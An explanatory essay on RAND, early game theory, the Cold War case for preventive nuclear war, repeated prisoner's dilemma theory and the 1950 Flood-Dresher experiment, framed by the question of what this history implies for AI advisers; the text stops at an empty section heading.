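# Cold War game theory, the case for preventive nuclear war, and what the record implies for AI advisers

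## Game theory, RAND and the American atomic monopoly

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose. It took its modern form in the 1940s, and for about fifteen years after the Second World War its leading center was the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, funded mostly by the Air Force. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949, and then a large lead that its planners expected to shrink. Some American officers, officials and scientists argued that the country should fight the Soviet Union before the lead was gone. They included John von Neumann, the mathematician who did most to create game theory and an adviser to RAND. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both refused to start such a war.

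Game theory and the talk of preventive nuclear war shared some years and a few people, but that is far from showing that one produced the other. People often join these facts into a story in which game theory led people to recommend a nuclear war and moral scruples prevented it. It is not obvious that this happened. If it did, it is an uncomfortable precedent for AI advisers (AI systems that recommend actions to a person who makes the decision), because such a system might apply the theory without having the scruples.

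### RAND and its client

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces during World War II, believed scientists had done a great deal for American air power and feared that their partnership with the military would end in peacetime. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) traces RAND to a meeting Arnold held in October 1945 with an MIT researcher and the heads of the Douglas Aircraft Company. By March 1946, "Project RAND" (for "research and development") was running as a division of Douglas under an Air Forces contract. According to RAND's *Our History*, its purpose was to keep "the civilian brainpower" that had helped win the war.

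Douglas's managers thought that housing private advisers to the Air Force was hurting their chances of selling it airplanes, and RAND's researchers disliked working inside a manufacturer. In May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit, helped by an interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation. Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation* puts the loan at $1 million. The Air Force continued to provide most of RAND's funding until 1962.

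The air force wanted mathematicians mostly because they had been useful in the war. Operations research, the application of mathematics to military problems such as how best to run a bombing campaign, had produced results that officers could see. A wartime body called the Applied Mathematics Panel had then tried, without much success, to build a general measure of "military worth", and three of its former staff brought that ambition to RAND, where researchers spoke of a "science of warfare". One of the three, John Williams, who came to head the Mathematics Department, argued that if scientific method had worked on small pieces of warfare, it might work on the whole subject.

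Game theory was a small part of RAND's work. In the first half of 1949 the Mathematics Department had 12 percent of RAND's research budget, against 29 percent for the Missiles Department. By Hounshell's account, the core of the work was systems analysis, which compared whole combinations of weapons, bases and tactics to find the best one. The first big systems analysis was Edwin Paxson's study of strategic bombing, finished just after the first Soviet atomic test. It included calculations for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs and favored large numbers of cheap, old-fashioned aircraft. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, hated it. The study also failed to account for how little fissile material the country had. RAND's staff came to call the underlying trouble the "specification problem". A method for finding the best option is no help until somebody has defined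 "best", and it was far from clear what that meant in a nuclear war.

Game theory had the same problem. In the summer of 1948, the economist Kenneth Arrow was at RAND, thinking about how to apply the theory to Soviet-American relations. The theory requires each player to have a utility function, a numerical scale of how much it values each outcome. Olaf Helmer, a philosopher by training, told Arrow that people may have utility functions, but he was bothered by the question of what it would mean for the United States to have one. Arrow's attempt at an answer grew into *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Its central theorem is that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem was a major advance in economics but did little to resolve Helmer's concern.

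RAND was the world's leading center for game theory, but Charles Hitch, who ran its Economics Department, called the theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes. According to Hounshell, this was because the early theory fitted a single nuclear exchange between two enemies almost perfectly but fitted little else, since games with several moves, changing players and shared losses were too hard to formalize. Hitch's remark is a reason to doubt that the Air Force acted directly on game theory's results.

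### From zero-sum games to the prisoner's dilemma

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their strongest results concern two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose a bomber can attack either of two equally valuable targets, and the defender has enough fighters to guard only one. If the bomber finds the target unguarded, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1; if the fighters are there, the reverse. Any predictable choice is a bad one, for either side. But a player who picks at random with equal odds gets an average of 0 whatever the opponent does. Choosing by such odds is a "mixed strategy". Writing *E*(*x*, *y*) for the first player's average payoff when the two use mixed strategies *x* and *y*, the central theorem is that, in every such game with finitely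 many options,

$$\max_x \min_y E(x,y) = \min_y \max_x E(x,y).$$

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. Since the two are equal, the game has a definite value, and each player can use the theory to find a strategy that secures it. The adviser doesn't have to guess whether the enemy is clever, reckless or well informed.

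It disappears once both sides can lose together, as they plainly can in a nuclear war. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, a note of about a page that appeared in January 1950, extended the theory to any number of players and any pattern of payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In symbols, if *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, *s*ᵢ\* that player's equilibrium strategy and *s*₋ᵢ\* everyone else's, then

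$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*ᵢ. Nash proved that at least one equilibrium always exists once mixed strategies are allowed. The proof takes each combination of strategies, collects the best replies to it, and uses a theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani to show that some combination must be among the best replies to itself.

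Nash noted that the extension loses a property of two-person zero-sum games, in which each player has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium. Other games can have several equilibria, some much worse than others, and the definition alone is not enough to choose between them.

Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, interpret an equilibrium as advice given to all the players at once. If the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it while the others follow theirs. Equilibrium advice passes what they call an announcement test, because nobody would want to reconsider after hearing everyone's strategy read aloud. This is a sensible condition, but RAND advised only one of the players. An adviser to one side still needs to predict what the other side will do, and an equilibrium provides that prediction only if the other side is reasoning in the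 same way.

The exception is when a player has a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others choose. Beliefs about the opponent then become irrelevant again. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have a dominant strategy, but both would be better off if neither used it. In the matrix below, each pair lists the row player's ranking first, with 4 as the best outcome and 1 as the worst.

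| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. So Row should defect either way, and the same reasoning holds for Column. Both defect and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

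The entries here are only ranks, so they don't show how much better 4 is than 3, and experimenters need actual amounts. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, use a standard version in which mutual cooperation pays each player 10, a lone cooperator gets 0, a lone defector gets between 10 and 20, and mutual defection pays each player between 0 and 10. Keeping the lone defector's payoff under 20 ensures that the pair earns the most in total when both cooperate. Any numbers within those limits produce the same dilemma, though people's willingness to cooperate may well depend on which numbers are used.

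Two RAND mathematicians, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma and had two colleagues play it in January 1950. The players mostly cooperated. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) wrote that the purpose of this line of work was to find out how far the theory applied to how people actually behave. According to Holt and Roth, Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, later saw the payoffs on a blackboard at RAND while preparing a talk for the psychologists at Stanford, and made up a story to go with them. In the story, a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners an inducement to confess, and both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. Rasmusen (2005) identifies the original text of the story as "A Two-Person Dilemma", a set of unpublished notes from May 1950.

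### Preventive war, preemptive attack and retaliation

Whether "defect" can be read as "attack", and the theory as a call for war, depends on the kind of attack meant. Writers on the subject often confuse preemption with prevention. In a monograph for the US Army, the strategist Colin Gray argues that hardly anyone objects to preemption, and that the arguments said to be about preemption are really about prevention.

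A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy will strike within days or hours. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. A state starts a preventive war because it expects a later war to be worse, though no attack is imminent. German leaders accepted war in the summer of 1914 partly because they thought Russia would soon be too strong to beat. International law generally permits a truly preemptive attack as self-defense and generally forbids a preventive one.

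Preemption and preventive war also call for different knowledge. To weigh preemption, a government has to judge existing forces and whether the enemy already intends to attack. To weigh preventive war, it has to forecast both years ahead, and the case weakens with every doubt about whether the later war would come at all. Retaliation answers an attack that has already happened. Its main use is as a threat made beforehand to persuade the enemy not to attack, which strategists call deterrence.

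Neither the American plans for atomic bombing in the late 1940s nor the talk of using atomic weapons in Korea is evidence that anyone wanted a preventive war. Though they look bloodthirsty, the plans were for retaliation after a Soviet invasion, and the talk about Korea concerned a war already under way.

The prisoner's dilemma is an imperfect model of preventive war. In that game a player's favorite outcome is to defect against someone who cooperates, which would mean that a government prefers a successful unprovoked attack to continued peace. Perhaps some did, but this is an assumption, and if a government ranks peace higher, attacking is no longer dominant. The game also leaves out change over time. Defecting is best in the one-shot game even if neither side is gaining on the other, whereas the better-now-than-later argument, that a state losing its military lead should fight before the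 lead is gone, depends entirely on that change. A formal case for preventive war would have to come from a different model.

### The closing window, 1945 to 1955

That argument depends on timing, and most of the relevant dates are in Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Two weeks later Stalin sets up a committee to run a crash program. |
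| May 1949 | A committee of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reports that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, several years before the CIA thought probable. |
| January 1950 | Nash's note appears. Dresher and Flood run their experiment at RAND. |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman announces that the United States will develop the hydrogen bomb, and orders a review of strategy. |
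| April 1950 | The review, NSC 68, reaches Truman. |
| June 1950 | The Korean War begins. |
| 1 November 1952 | The American "Mike" test demonstrates the hydrogen bomb, with a yield of 10 megatons. |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb. |
| October 1953 | Eisenhower adopts a policy that leans more on nuclear weapons, partly to save money. |
| Spring 1954 | The United States tests a device more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. |
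| 1954 | Eisenhower rejects preventive war as American policy. |
| November 1955 | A Soviet test shows that it too can build a full hydrogen bomb. |

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly but left most of the American advantage in place. By Holloway's figures, the Soviet Union had produced enough plutonium for its second and third bombs by the end of 1949. Truman ordered a top-secret review of American strategy in light of a probable Soviet atomic arsenal and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb. The resulting paper, *NSC 68* (1950), estimated that Soviet forces would be capable of a surprise nuclear strike on American territory within four or five years, which put the end of the window for preventive war at about 1954 or 1955. *NSC 68* considered war, isolation and existing policy, but recommended a fourth course, a rapid build-up of Western strength.

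The United States could have done less with its atomic lead than the word "monopoly" suggests. The emergency war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949 assumed that bombing would not stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe, and that the allies would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, much as they had in the Second World War. Holloway concludes that in the first five postwar years neither side's military planners thought the atomic bomb could win a world war by itself. A president who read such plans had a practical reason to reject preventive war.

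### The question and the evidence

Did people reject formal advice to start a nuclear war, and would they reject it if it came from an AI system? The answer to the first question is yes only if two things are true. First, someone must have derived a recommendation for war from an explicit model of choices, payoffs and beliefs; a confident opinion from somebody good at mathematics doesn't count. Second, the people who refused must have done so for reasons the model left out. The usual candidate is a norm of restraint, a shared belief that starting a nuclear war is wrong or unthinkable regardless of its expected costs. If Truman refused because the war looked unwinnable, he was agreeing with a calculation, and his case offers little reassurance about a leader whose adviser calculates that the war can be won.

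There is no public record of a leader deciding for or against nuclear war on an AI system's recommendation, so all the evidence is indirect. Theory can establish which strategy follows from a given model, and how much that strategy changes with the payoffs or beliefs, but not whether anyone in Washington used the model. Laboratory experiments show how people behave when they know the payoffs exactly, but with only a few dollars at stake. Documents come from the real decisions, but officials write down reasons for many purposes besides recording why they acted. Researchers can put people and language models through the same simulated crisis and compare their choices, but no lives are at stake. Studies of advice measure how much weight people give to a recommendation and whether it matters that a machine made it, usually on questions far less serious than whether to start a war.

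## What theory advises in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Dresher and Flood's two colleagues played their game 100 times, and they knew the number of rounds from the start. Under standard theory, both players should defect in every round if they know when the game ends and each is certain enough about how the other reasons, even though repetition lets a player punish a defection in a later round. Fairly small changes in what the players know, or in how strictly they optimize, change the advice to cooperating for most of the game.

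These are the RAND payoffs in cents, with Row's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Defecting is a dominant strategy for both players. It earns Row half a cent more than cooperating if Column cooperates and 1 cent more if Column defects. It earns Column 1 cent more if Row cooperates and 1.5 cents more if Row defects. Column earns more than Row in every outcome except the one where only Row defects. Over 100 rounds, constant cooperation by both players earns Row 50 cents and Column a dollar, while constant defection by both earns Row nothing and Column 50 cents.

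### Reasoning back from round 100

Backward induction means solving a game by working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start. No rounds follow round 100, so it is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and both players defect. They can foresee this in round 99, so what Row will earn in round 100, *V*, is the same whatever Row does now. If Column cooperates in round 99, Row gets 1 + *V* by defecting and 0.5 + *V* by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 + *V* by defecting and −1 + *V* by cooperating. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and so does Column. The same comparison settles round 98, with *V* now standing for Row's earnings in rounds 99 and 100 together. Repeating the argument for the 97 earlier rounds shows that both players defect in every round.

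Even clever threats can't sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) note in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that both players defect throughout in every Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players have a plan that includes some cooperation. There must be a last round in which either of them cooperates, and a player who cooperates then would gain in that round by defecting instead. The worst the other player could do in reply is defect in every later round, which the plan already called for.

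Even a trusted mediator can't get self-interested players to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Suppose the mediator privately recommends a move to each player in every round, and each is willing to follow as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and it often allows better outcomes than players can reach separately. But according to Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the only recommendation the players will follow in this game is to defect every time.

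The argument for defecting in every round of a 100-round game requires more assumptions than the argument for defecting in a single game. In a single prisoner's dilemma, players only have to know their own payoffs. Over 100 rounds, both also have to know the length of the game and care only about the cents. In round 100, it is enough for each player to be rational. For the argument to hold in round 99, Row must know that Column is rational and will therefore defect in round 100 whatever happens. In round 98, Row must also know that Column knows that Row is rational. By round 1, the argument requires 99 levels of such knowledge. Theorists usually cover them all by assuming common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both players are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

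Theorists dispute whether even this is enough. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players take turns and see every earlier move. The RAND players moved simultaneously, so the theorem doesn't cover their game directly. The economist Ken Binmore had argued in 1987 that rational players need not stick to their backward-induction strategies once somebody has departed from them. Suppose Column cooperates in round 1. By the backward-induction argument, a rational Column would never do that, so Row has to give up one of the assumptions and might well conclude that Column returns favors. But if cooperating can lead Row to that conclusion, it may have been sensible for Column to cooperate. Aumann's proof applies when the assumptions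 hold throughout the game, so it is much less help to a player who has just seen one of them fail.

### What the opponent is likely to do

A player who wants advice doesn't usually know that the opponent is rational, let alone that the opponent knows that they know it. The useful question is how the opponent will respond. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won a well-known computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Here is what three plans earn over 100 rounds against it, in cents:

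| Plan | Row's total | Column's total |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in every round | 1 | 51.5 |
| Cooperate in every round | 50 | 100 |
| Cooperate for 99 rounds, then defect | 50.5 | 101 |

The last plan is the best one available. Constant defection earns the temptation payoff in round 1 but leads to 99 rounds of mutual defection, so either player makes 49.5 cents less than by waiting until the last round to defect. Against someone who always cooperates, constant defection would be excellent advice, earning Row one dollar or Column two.

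How confident must Row be that Column plays tit-for-tat? Suppose the only alternative is that Column always defects. Row can test this by cooperating in round 1. If Column defects, Row defects from then on, and the test has cost 1 cent. If Column cooperates, Row keeps cooperating through round 99 and ends up 49.5 cents better off than a constant defector would. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, give a general formula for the break-even probability in a game of *n* rounds:

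$$p^* = \frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(n-1)(R-P)}$$

Here *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating alone. With the RAND payoffs, *p*\* in the 100-round game is about 2 percent for Row and 3 percent for Column. It would be 18 and 25 percent in a ten-round game, and 100 percent in a one-round game, where no amount of optimism justifies cooperating. In the 100-round game, constant defection is good advice for Row only if Row is at least 98 percent sure that Column is a constant defector.

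Tit-for-tat is not a winning strategy in general. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, examined Axelrod's best-known simulation, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Cooperation did well there partly because Axelrod had restricted which strategies could enter, and with that restriction constant defection was no longer an equilibrium. Nachbar also ran simulations that kept the finite game's equilibria. In these, cooperation could flourish for a long time, but players who defected a little earlier than the rest eventually wiped it out.

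### A small doubt about the other player

The break-even calculation assumes that Column either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. A selfish opponent who thinks ahead could instead imitate tit-for-tat. Kreps and his coauthors analyzed this possibility. In their main model, Column believes there is a small probability δ that Row can only play tit-for-tat, and that Row is otherwise rational and selfish. Both players know how long the game is.

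If Row does something that tit-for-tat would not, Column learns that Row is rational, and backward induction leads both to defect for the rest of the game. Deviating therefore earns Row at most one temptation payoff, and playing tit-for-tat is worth more when many rounds remain. Column can always try cooperating until Row defects, which is worth roughly δ, the probability that Row is a tit-for-tat player, times the benefit of mutual cooperation in all the remaining rounds. By playing tit-for-tat, Row earns nearly as much as Column does. With enough rounds left, a rational Row behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, Column can't tell the difference, and both have good reason to cooperate. The main theorem is that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game both players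 cooperate in nearly every round.

"Long enough" may be very long. Kreps and colleagues scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. If *a* is the payoff for defecting alone and *b* for cooperating alone, a rational Row is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than

$$\frac{2a-4b+2\delta}{\delta}$$

rounds remain. Row's RAND payoffs translate into *a* = 2 and *b* = −2. If both players had those payoffs and the doubt were 10 percent, the formula would give 122 rounds, which is more than the RAND game had. The true threshold could be a lot lower, since the proof uses generous estimates and its inventors say so. But the theorem doesn't show that two rational players with a slight doubt would have cooperated at RAND. It shows that they might have, and that in a much longer game they would.

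The doubt also has to be of the right kind. If Column wonders whether Row enjoys mutual cooperation, but everybody knows that Column is selfish, constant defection is again the only equilibrium. If each has this doubt about the other, cooperation becomes possible, but only if both also expect it. A reputation for unconditional kindness is useless because, as Cooper and colleagues explain, selfish players have a reason to pose as cooperators only if real cooperators would stop cooperating with somebody who defected.

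Cooperation can last even when both players know the facts. Suppose Row is rational and Column knows it, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row keeps pretending not to be rational, hoping to fool Column, and Column plays along because that brings a better result than exposing the pretense. The same thing happens if Row knows that Column knows, but Column isn't sure of that. The argument works for any number of further layers, so cooperation collapses only when Row's rationality is common knowledge.

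Neyman's *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium.

### Ignoring the last half cent

Backward induction also assumes that players will take any gain, however small. The economist Roy Radner asked what happens if they settle for a nearly optimal payoff. In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone, whereas Nash's condition allows no gain at all.

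Suppose both RAND players adopt a "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. The most profitable time to defect is round 100, when it's too late for punishment. Defecting then gains Row half a cent or Column one cent, which is 1 percent of what each would earn by cooperating throughout. If neither player cares about so small a gain, they can cooperate for all 100 rounds. Radner's own example, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, was a cartel. Firms content with profits close to what their best responses would earn could keep a cartel going for any given length of time, provided that the industry lasted long enough relative to the number of firms.

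Friedman and Oprea find an idea from a later paper by Radner more useful, and it doesn't require the players to be in equilibrium. Suppose Column is playing a grim trigger but plans to start defecting at some unknown round regardless. Row would do best to defect one round earlier. If Row instead plans to wait until round 100, defecting sooner only if Column does, this costs Row at most 1.5 cents, however early Column defects. With the roles reversed, waiting costs Column at most 2.5 cents. Defecting much too early can cost nearly 50 cents. Waiting is therefore almost a dominant strategy against opponents of this kind, and an adviser could recommend it without knowing when the opponent plans to defect.

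One can object that half a cent is negligible only from a distance. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) considers players who discount future payoffs, so that a large gain in a distant round looks small at the start but is full size when the round arrives. If players must be nearly optimizing when they act, and the last-round temptation is bigger than ε, they defect in the last round and the argument unravels as before. In the RAND game, much therefore depends on whether Row would pass up half a cent in round 100, with nothing left to lose. Someone who finds half a cent too small to think about probably would, but it is harder to believe that a player facing a large last-round temptation would do the same.

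### Players who cannot count to 100

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman keeps the players perfectly selfish and fully informed but limits how complicated their strategies can be. Each strategy is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat needs two states. Cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting needs 100, because the machine has to count the rounds.

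This already produces cooperation if the machines are small, say with no more than 50 states each. A machine that has cooperated with a cooperator for 50 rounds must then return to an earlier state, so it will go on cooperating to the end. It can't wait until round 100 to defect, and any earlier defection it can make against a grim trigger lowers its total payoff. Two grim triggers are therefore an exact equilibrium, and they cooperate in every round.

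Neyman's theorem is more surprising, since it also covers machines with far more states than the game has rounds. For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both machines have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within 1/*k* of full cooperation. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every player's machine can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, the original equilibria return and everybody defects. An opponent's moves over 100 rounds can form 2^100 sequences, or about 10^30. Human players surely have too few states to cover them all, and so does any physical computer that has to list every sequence. But a computer can run the backward-induction argument without listing them, since the argument takes only a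 few sentences and recommends constant defection, a strategy with a single state.

### When nobody knows which round is last

All of this applies to a game with a known end. Backward induction starts from the last round, so it can't be used if there might always be another. Nash made this point in his comments on the RAND experiment.

Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *q*, and both players use grim triggers. Row expects 0.5/(1 − *q*) cents from cooperating, against 1 cent from defecting now and nothing afterward, so cooperating is at least as good if *q* is at least one half. Column expects 1/(1 − *q*) cents from cooperating, against 2 cents from defecting now and half a cent in each later round, so Column needs *q* to be at least two thirds. At two thirds, the game lasts three rounds on average. Rational players with common knowledge of everything can therefore cooperate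 in a game that will probably end within a few rounds, but not in one that is certain to last exactly 100 rounds.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game, but so is constant defection, and so are many patterns in between, a result known as the folk theorem. The theory therefore doesn't require players to cooperate, and an adviser would still have to judge which equilibrium the other player expects.

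### Perfect advice

Suppose an adviser never miscalculates, has sensible beliefs about the other player, and advises only Row. If Column is an ordinary person, the adviser should normally recommend cooperating for most of the game. The RAND players mostly cooperated, and Row needs only about a 2 percent chance that Column is a reciprocator for cooperation to be worthwhile. The adviser would also recommend defecting near the end, at a point that depends on when it expects Column to defect.

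If both players have such an adviser, and it is common knowledge that each has one and will follow it, both advisers recommend defecting from round 1. Row and Column together earn 50 cents instead of $1.50, so perfect advice has cost them a dollar. Neither adviser has made a mistake, because either client would have done worse by cooperating alone.

Common knowledge that both players will follow perfect advice harms cooperation more than the quality of the advice does. If Row acquires a perfect adviser in secret, Column still has doubts about Row, and Row has every reason to preserve them. Even if Column finds out, cooperation can survive as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. It can also survive if everyone knows about the advisers but suspects that a player might overrule one. Cooperation that depends on limited reasoning is similarly robust. Neyman gives a version of the theorem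 in which only the weaker player's machine has to stay below the exponential limit, so nearly full cooperation remains possible in a long game if one side has unlimited reasoning, but not if both do.

Two players might also consult the same adviser, or two copies of it. If the copies are bound to recommend the same move, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation is better for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the disagreement over whether a player should then cooperate. Evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about the other player's, favors cooperating if the two choices match often enough. In a single round with the RAND payoffs, they would have to match more than 80 percent of the time for Row and about 86 percent for Column. Causal decision theory counts only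 the effects of a choice. Because Row's move has no effect on Column's, the theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy. What counts as "perfect advice" therefore depends on which theory one chooses, and philosophers have argued about that for decades without settling it.

When the players don't know which round will be the last, the advisers don't need any of these complications. If another round is likely enough, they can publicly recommend grim triggers to both players, and neither will have a reason to do anything else.

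## The RAND experiment of 1950 and later laboratory tests

Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, and John Williams of RAND's Mathematics Department played Dresher and Flood's game without advisers. Together they cooperated on 73 percent of their moves. One game between two colleagues is far too little to prove that real people are better than game theorists expect, though writers often cite it as proof. Nash complained that the players hadn't cooperated enough. Later experiments are much better evidence. In a long enough game, most people learn to cooperate at first and defect near the end. With experience they slowly start defecting a little earlier, though some people never do.

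### One hundred rounds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people would learn to reach a Nash equilibrium in a game without binding agreements, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, explains that they deliberately picked a hard case for the theory, in which equilibrium play paid so much less than cooperation that they expected the players to stray from it. Alchian and Williams told each other only their choices, and each logged comments during the game.

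Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* gives the number of times each player cooperated, 68 for Alchian and 78 for Williams. Roth gives their winnings, which were 40 cents for Alchian and 65 cents for Williams. At the equilibrium they would have earned nothing and 50 cents. Only one set of outcomes fits all these figures:

| | Williams cooperated | Williams defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperated** | 60 rounds | 8 rounds |
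| **Alchian defected** | 18 rounds | 14 rounds |

Williams cooperated ten more times than Alchian, so Alchian must have defected alone ten more times than he cooperated alone. He gained a cent each time he defected alone and lost a cent each time he cooperated alone, which accounts for 10 of his 40 cents. The other 30 must have come from mutual cooperation, which earned him half a cent a round, so both men cooperated in 60 rounds. The rest of the table follows by subtraction. It implies that Williams earned 65 cents, as Roth reports, so the two accounts support each other.

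Alchian began by expecting both players to defect. Williams tried cooperating early and had to wait for Alchian to catch on. After about ten rounds they were mostly cooperating, but Alchian still defected from time to time because he resented earning half as much as Williams when they both cooperated. Williams would punish him by defecting on the next move. After one of Alchian's defections, Williams wrote "The stinker," and he later called Alchian a knave and an opportunist. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Fairness vs Goodness* quotes more of the log, in which Williams wrote "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way," and Alchian wrote "He won't share. He'll punish me for trying!"

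Alchian had a reasonable case for equal pay. If he had defected once in every five rounds and Williams had tolerated it, each would have earned 60 cents. That was more than Alchian could get from constant mutual cooperation, and more than Williams could get at the equilibrium. But Williams would have earned a dollar if both always cooperated, and he held out for that. The dispute left Alchian with 10 cents less than constant cooperation would have earned him, and Williams with 35 cents less. Williams still earned slightly more than he would have under the equal division.

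Both players cooperated in every round from 83 through 98. Their comments show that they had been thinking about the end for some time. Each could see that it made sense to defect in round 100, and Alchian worried about how to start defecting before Williams did. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

The log contains little sign of altruism. Williams seems to have cooperated because he thought it paid, and he treated Alchian's defections as bad behavior that he could train Alchian to stop. Alchian cooperated while planning when to stop cooperating. They were angry with each other for much of the game, but together they still earned more than twice what two equilibrium players would have.

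### Nash's complaint and Flood's reply

Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comment on the experiment in their report. He objected that they had treated 100 linked rounds as 100 tests of a one-shot game. He argued that the players were playing one large game, in which a strategy has to include reactions to everything the other player has done. He acknowledged that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium of the large game. But he thought 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason back from the end, so people would play roughly as if the game had no fixed end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". This describes the last 18 rounds quite well, although Nash had already seen the results when he wrote it.

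Nash was surprised by how much money Alchian and Williams had wasted. "One would have thought them more rational," he wrote. The economist Barkley Rosser told a different story, reprinted by Econlib (2013), in which Nash was visiting RAND at the time and the outcome upset him. Rosser was passing on an anecdote more than sixty years old. If Nash was upset, his written comment suggests that too little cooperation bothered him, rather than too much.

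Nash also suggested a better test of the one-shot equilibrium, in which experimenters would rotate players among different opponents and tell nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. He and three other mathematicians gave similar advice in 1954, after running bargaining experiments together. They warned against keeping the same players together, since people treat a run of games as a single complicated one. They also recommended unequal payoffs, so that players would have no obviously fair division to settle on. Flood and Dresher's payoffs were already unequal, but fairness still mattered to the players, and Alchian complained about the inequality.

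Flood and Dresher said they welcomed Nash's comments but would not change their interpretation. They took the result as evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to choose equilibrium strategies. They thought it favored a "split-the-difference" principle, under which two bargainers share equally whatever they gain by cooperating.

The winnings only modestly support this. Constant cooperation would have earned each player 50 cents more than the equilibrium. The pair earned $1.05 together, about midway between the 50 cents of the equilibrium and the $1.50 of full cooperation. They also shared the gain unequally, with Alchian finishing 40 cents above his equilibrium earnings and Williams only 15 cents above his.

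In the 1958 version of the report, Flood suggests a third reading, in which people who play the same game repeatedly start near an equilibrium and then try to find a better one. This is quite close to Nash's view, since he described a pair of grim triggers in his comment as very nearly an equilibrium.

Nash was surely right that the experiment did not test the one-shot game. But he conceded a lot with this defense, because the players also came nowhere near the exact equilibrium of the 100-round game. If they missed it because nobody can think through 100 steps, then the equilibrium poorly predicts how people will play long games, however sound the mathematics is.

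A single pair is enough to refute the claim that everybody plays the equilibrium, but we can't infer from it how many pairs would cooperate. Nor can we tell which explanation of cooperation is right, since a player who was building a reputation, one who couldn't reason backward from round 100 and one who didn't care about half a cent might all have produced much the same record. Alchian and Williams were colleagues playing for small sums, and they knew they would meet again at work. They also weren't rejecting game theorists' advice, since nobody had given them any.

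### The used car and the secretaries

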